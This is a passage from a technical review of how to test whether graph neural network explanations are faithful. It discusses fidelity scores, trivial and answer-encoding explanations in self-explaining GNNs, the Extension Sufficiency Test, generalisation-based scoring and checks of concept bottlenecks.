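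Cutting a subgraph out of a graph shifts the distribution of inputs. That shift also affects the prediction, so the link between subgraph and prediction mixes the subgraph's effect with the effect of the shift. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) separates the two with the front-door adjustment, a method from causal statistics that estimates an effect through an intermediate variable when an unobserved factor influences both the cause and the result.

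*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes robust fidelity, which repeatedly deletes random subsets of edges and averages the effects. The altered graphs stay closer to the original, but they may still contain enough evidence for the same answer. For example, if a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either is enough for the network, deleting a few bonds from one of them has no effect.

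Replacing parts of a graph instead of removing them avoids shrinking it. BAGEL uses a score that keeps the explanation's features and averages the prediction over possible values of all other features. Swapping the part outside the explanation for that of another graph keeps both parts realistic, but the connections between them may not be. For example, a random swap could give a carbon atom five bonds.

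*GInX-Eval* (2023) aims to evaluate explanations without leaving the training distribution. Besides edge rankings from real explanation methods, it includes three reference rankings: a random one, one that follows the dataset's annotations, and one that inverts them. If the network used the annotated part of the graph, a sound test should score the annotation ranking well above the inverted one. A test that can't do this on a network with a known rule has little value on other networks.

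### Annotated substructures may not be what the network used

Comparing an explanation with annotated substructures has the advantage of not requiring altered graphs. Niu and colleagues evaluated their concepts this way on the Solubility and Benzene datasets. But the annotations describe the task, and a network can make correct predictions using a different cue from the annotated one.

Faber and colleagues made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) and built three test tasks, named infection, community and saturation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a popular benchmark in which the annotated substructure is a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. The whole house, the square alone and the triangle alone each led the network to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with about the same certainty. An explanation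 that highlights only the triangle would lose points for leaving out the rest of the house, though the network may not need it.

To fix this, the paper searches for the most compact motif from which the particular trained network predicts the correct class with certainty, and uses that motif as the standard. The search takes extra computation, and it judges motifs by feeding them to the network in isolation, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns.

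*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explanation methods on three annotated datasets, two synthetic and one molecular. Methods that scored well on necessity and sufficiency also tended to agree with the annotations, with strongly positive rank correlations. The paper concludes that these scores can be used in place of annotations when a dataset has none. The results support using either test to rank methods on similar datasets. They can't establish that an individual explanation is faithful, and the two tests may agree because the networks happened to learn the annotated rule.

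### Minimal explanations with zero faithfulness

Self-explaining GNNs were supposed to make faithfulness tests less important. In these models, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier receives only that subgraph. The explanation is therefore part of the computation, as in a concept bottleneck.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyse common training objectives for self-explainable graph neural networks. They show that if a network is perfectly accurate and its extractor either fully includes or fully excludes each edge, the training loss is lowest when the extractor picks the smallest subgraph that the classifier still assigns to the same class as the whole graph. They call this subgraph a trivial explanation and prove that its faithfulness can be zero.

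Their example is the rule "the graph has at least one edge". In a triangle, a single edge is enough for a positive answer, so it is a trivial explanation. Changes to the other two edges can't affect the prediction as long as this one remains, so its sufficiency is 1. But if we delete it, two edges remain and the answer is still positive. No change to the explanation matters, so its necessity is 1 − exp(0) = 0, and so is the harmonic mean. Only an explanation with all three edges has a necessity above zero. (In this version d is 1 if the class changes and 0 otherwise. By the formula, necessity then can't exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, although the paper gives the maximum as 1.)

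The explanation can still be true despite the zero, because the graph contains three separate reasons for the same answer and the explanation gives only one. The same problem arises for a molecule with two purine rings, where removing either ring alone may not change the prediction.

More seriously, trivial explanations can hide which rule the network follows. A single edge also suffices to explain a positive answer under the rule "no node is isolated", so the two rules get identical explanations. If a graph has three nodes and only two of them share an edge, the extractor may explain the negative answer with any of the three nodes, not just the isolated one a reader would expect, because each node breaks the rule when taken alone.

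A prime implicant explanation is stricter. It is a smallest part of the graph that guarantees the answer no matter which other parts we add back. For "no node is isolated" in a triangle, two edges pass this test, but one edge fails because adding the third node without its edges breaks the rule. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation are the same for positive answers to rules of the form "the graph contains this motif", which covers many tasks in chemistry. For other rules, prime implicants can distinguish networks that trivial explanations can't, but they can be very large and take too long to find.

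### Explanations that only encode the answer

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the network makes its prediction. The extractor receives the whole graph, so it can determine the class itself and pass it to the classifier through an arbitrary choice of subgraph.

In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node for class 1 and the green node for class 0. The classifier only has to recognise the selected node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation is a node that occurs in every graph and doesn't show that the prediction depends on the count.

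A theorem shows that five published designs can reach the best possible training objective this way if every graph contains such a set of constant nodes and the extractor makes all-or-nothing choices. It does not show that training will find this solution.

Standard tests can miss this kind of unfaithful explanation. For example, if a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, the class is 0 and the explanation is the green node. Keeping only the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, and the extractor's rule for ties selects green again. The prediction is unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score on Fid−. Deleting edges also has no effect, because the rule counts nodes.

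The paper's own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), checks every graph that lies between the explanation and the full graph and records the largest change in the output. In the example, adding the violet node and the two blue nodes to the green one flips the prediction, so the explanation fails. The six other nodes can be added back in 64 combinations, 6 of which flip the prediction. Real graphs have too many combinations to check, so the researchers try only 50 per graph.

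To compare tests, they needed explanations known to be unfaithful. They trained three self-explaining designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) on four datasets, with an added loss that forced the extractor to highlight irrelevant nodes. The forced explanations matched the intended ones closely in 11 of the 12 cases, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of SMGNN's forced explanations that each test rejected, where higher is better.

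| Dataset | Fid− | Random edge deletion | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 88 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 72 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences as graphs | 8 | 4 | 14 | 54 |

EST is the most reliable of the four, but it still accepted about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. Trying more combinations raised its rejection rate to about 65%.

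In a further experiment, the forced explanations were close to the human annotations, even though the network also relied on features outside them. An explanation designed to mislead can therefore agree closely with annotations.

Such explanations also arose without any manipulation. In these runs the researchers trained the networks normally, with settings that favour small explanations.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlight |
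|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |

As the last row shows, EST measures only sufficiency, so an explanation that includes everything always passes. EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because some of its partial graphs may be unlike the graphs the network was trained on. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept these false rejections as the lesser risk.

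GCBM's classifier receives concept scores instead of a subgraph, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A corresponding failure would occur if the GIN predicted the class and encoded it in the scores, which is an extreme form of concept leakage.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) proposes a test that works without deleting parts of graphs or using annotations. The test assumes that each graph has a causal part, which determines its class in the same way in every dataset, and a spurious part, whose link to the class varies between datasets. A network that relies on the causal part should therefore keep its accuracy on new kinds of graphs.

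The test takes the explanations from one method and trains a new GNN with them. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its prediction is sensitive to nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant. Then

score = (accuracy of the guided GNN − accuracy of an unguided GNN) / accuracy of the unguided GNN × 100%,

with both accuracies measured on graphs unlike the training graphs. If guidance raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, for example, the explanation method scores +10%.

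Zhang and colleagues used two datasets of molecules and two synthetic datasets. In the synthetic ones, a graph's class depends on triangles or pentagons. They made the negative synthetic graphs by removing one edge from every triangle or pentagon, so there are few other differences for the network to learn. They divided each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, trained on one part and tested on the other three. The study covers eight explanation methods, four types of GNN and 11,200 trained models. They report that the scores stay stable when the type of GNN or the shift in the data changes. They also report that guidance from correct annotations improves generalisation, which the test assumes.

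The score measures something different from the fidelity scores. Suppose a network classifies molecules by a spurious cue, and an explanation correctly identifies that cue. Using the explanation to train a new network would hurt generalisation, so the explanation would score poorly despite being faithful. An explanation that identified the true cause would score well even if it didn't reflect how the original network works. The test therefore suits a chemist who wants to learn about molecules, but not an auditor who wants to know what a deployed network does. The extra penalty could also improve generalisation just by making the network less sensitive, so the scores need to be compared with those for randomly marked nodes.

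### Testing explanations of a whole class

Fidelity scores usually apply to one graph at a time, whereas a bottleneck's weights describe a whole class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a class-level test that masks the subgraphs or prototypes with the largest weights for a class and measures how much the predictions change. If the predictions hardly change, those weights did not describe what drives predictions of that class.

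They apply the test to their own network, GraphOracle, which resembles GCBM. GraphOracle collects subgraphs by random walks and passes them and the full graph through a GIN. The dependency of a graph on a subgraph is exp(−D/2θ²), where D is the squared distance between their vectors and θ is a setting. With D = 2 and θ = 1, the dependency is 0.37. Further layers compute the class from these dependencies, and the last layer's weights show which subgraphs count for which class. A penalty pushes each subgraph towards a single class.

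Liu and colleagues report that ProtGNN and PGIB, two earlier networks that learn prototypes for each class, fail the masking test, while masking changes GraphOracle's predictions much more. GraphOracle also trains up to 12.76 times faster because it avoids their slow search for matching subgraphs.

If masking prototypes has little effect, they may be irrelevant, or other prototypes may supply the same evidence, as with the three edges of the triangle. Masking prototypes one by one and in growing groups would help to distinguish these cases. The test also doesn't establish what a dependency measures. The vectors for a graph and a subgraph can be close even if the graph doesn't contain the subgraph, so a weight can influence the prediction even when the subgraph drawn for it is wrong.

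### Testing a concept bottleneck in two stages

A bottleneck's explanation is faithful only if each score reflects a named substructure in the graph and the class follows from the scores. These two conditions need separate tests.

One can test whether GCBM's scores reflect the graph by removing or inserting a substructure and comparing the change in the scores with the change in the labels. Checking that only that substructure's score changes is too simple, because each label also depends on the counts of the other subtrees of the same height. In the earlier example, three subtrees of one height with counts of 3, 4 and 0 had labels of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Without the first subtree, the labels become 0, 1 and 0. A network that predicts its labels perfectly must therefore raise the second subtree's score, although its count has not changed.

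| Concept | Change in label | Change in score, network A | Change in score, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subtree | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.07 |
| Second subtree | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Third subtree | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

In this invented example, network A responds to the substructure. Network B may have predicted the original labels just as well, but it must have used something else in the molecule that usually occurs with the substructure.

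Editing a real molecule can't remove one concept in isolation, because subtrees overlap. Changing one atom changes every subtree of height k whose root is within k bonds of it. Deleting atoms would also produce molecules unlike those the model was trained on. Comparing pairs of real molecules that differ at a single site, which medicinal chemists call matched molecular pairs, avoids this second problem. DHFR consists largely of similar molecules, so it probably contains many such pairs.

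These pairs would test whether a score changes with the substructure its label names. Testing the name "purine ring" requires molecules that lose the ring but keep the subtrees. Extreme lookalikes, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl, need no experiment because an ordinary GNN must give both molecules the same scores.

**From score to class.** If the bottleneck's last layer is linear, the explanation of how scores determine the class is faithful by construction. Raising the purine score by 0.3 in GCBM-E shifts the balance towards class 0 by 0.395 × 0.3, or about 0.12, for any molecule. An experiment can still test whether correcting the scores leads to the correct class, including for molecules the model had already classified correctly.

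Edited scores can be unfamiliar too. If someone sets the third score in the example to 1 and leaves the others at 0.6 and 0.8, the squares add up to 2. In GCBM, the squares of the labels for subtrees of the same height add up to at most 1. These three subtrees have the same height, so no molecule has these labels. The linear layer still returns a class, but it isn't the prediction for any molecule whose scores are accurate.

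The stages can also be combined. Suppose the removed subtree has a weight of 0.5 in favour of class 0 and the second subtree has a weight of −0.3. In network A, the removal lowers class 0's lead by 0.27 through the first score and by another 0.05 through the second. An explanation that includes only the first weight would miss the indirect drop of 0.05.

Published work on graph bottlenecks has concentrated on the second stage. Niu and colleagues edited concept scores and last-layer weights, but they did not change a molecule and track its scores in either experiment. Their comparison with annotated atoms doesn't test the step from graph to score either, since it doesn't use the network's scores. Balaji and colleagues came closer by changing scores and checking the resulting molecules, but their network generates molecules, so that experiment tests the step from score to graph. No published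 test of the step from graph to score seems to exist for a GNN classifier with mined substructures as concepts.

Graph algorithms would be an easy place to start, because an edited graph is still an ordinary input. In the five-node graph used earlier for breadth-first search, only A is visited at the start, and D's one neighbour is B. Adding an edge between A and D gives D a visited neighbour, so D's score for hasVisitedNeighbours should rise from 0 to 1, and the other nine scores in the graph should not change.
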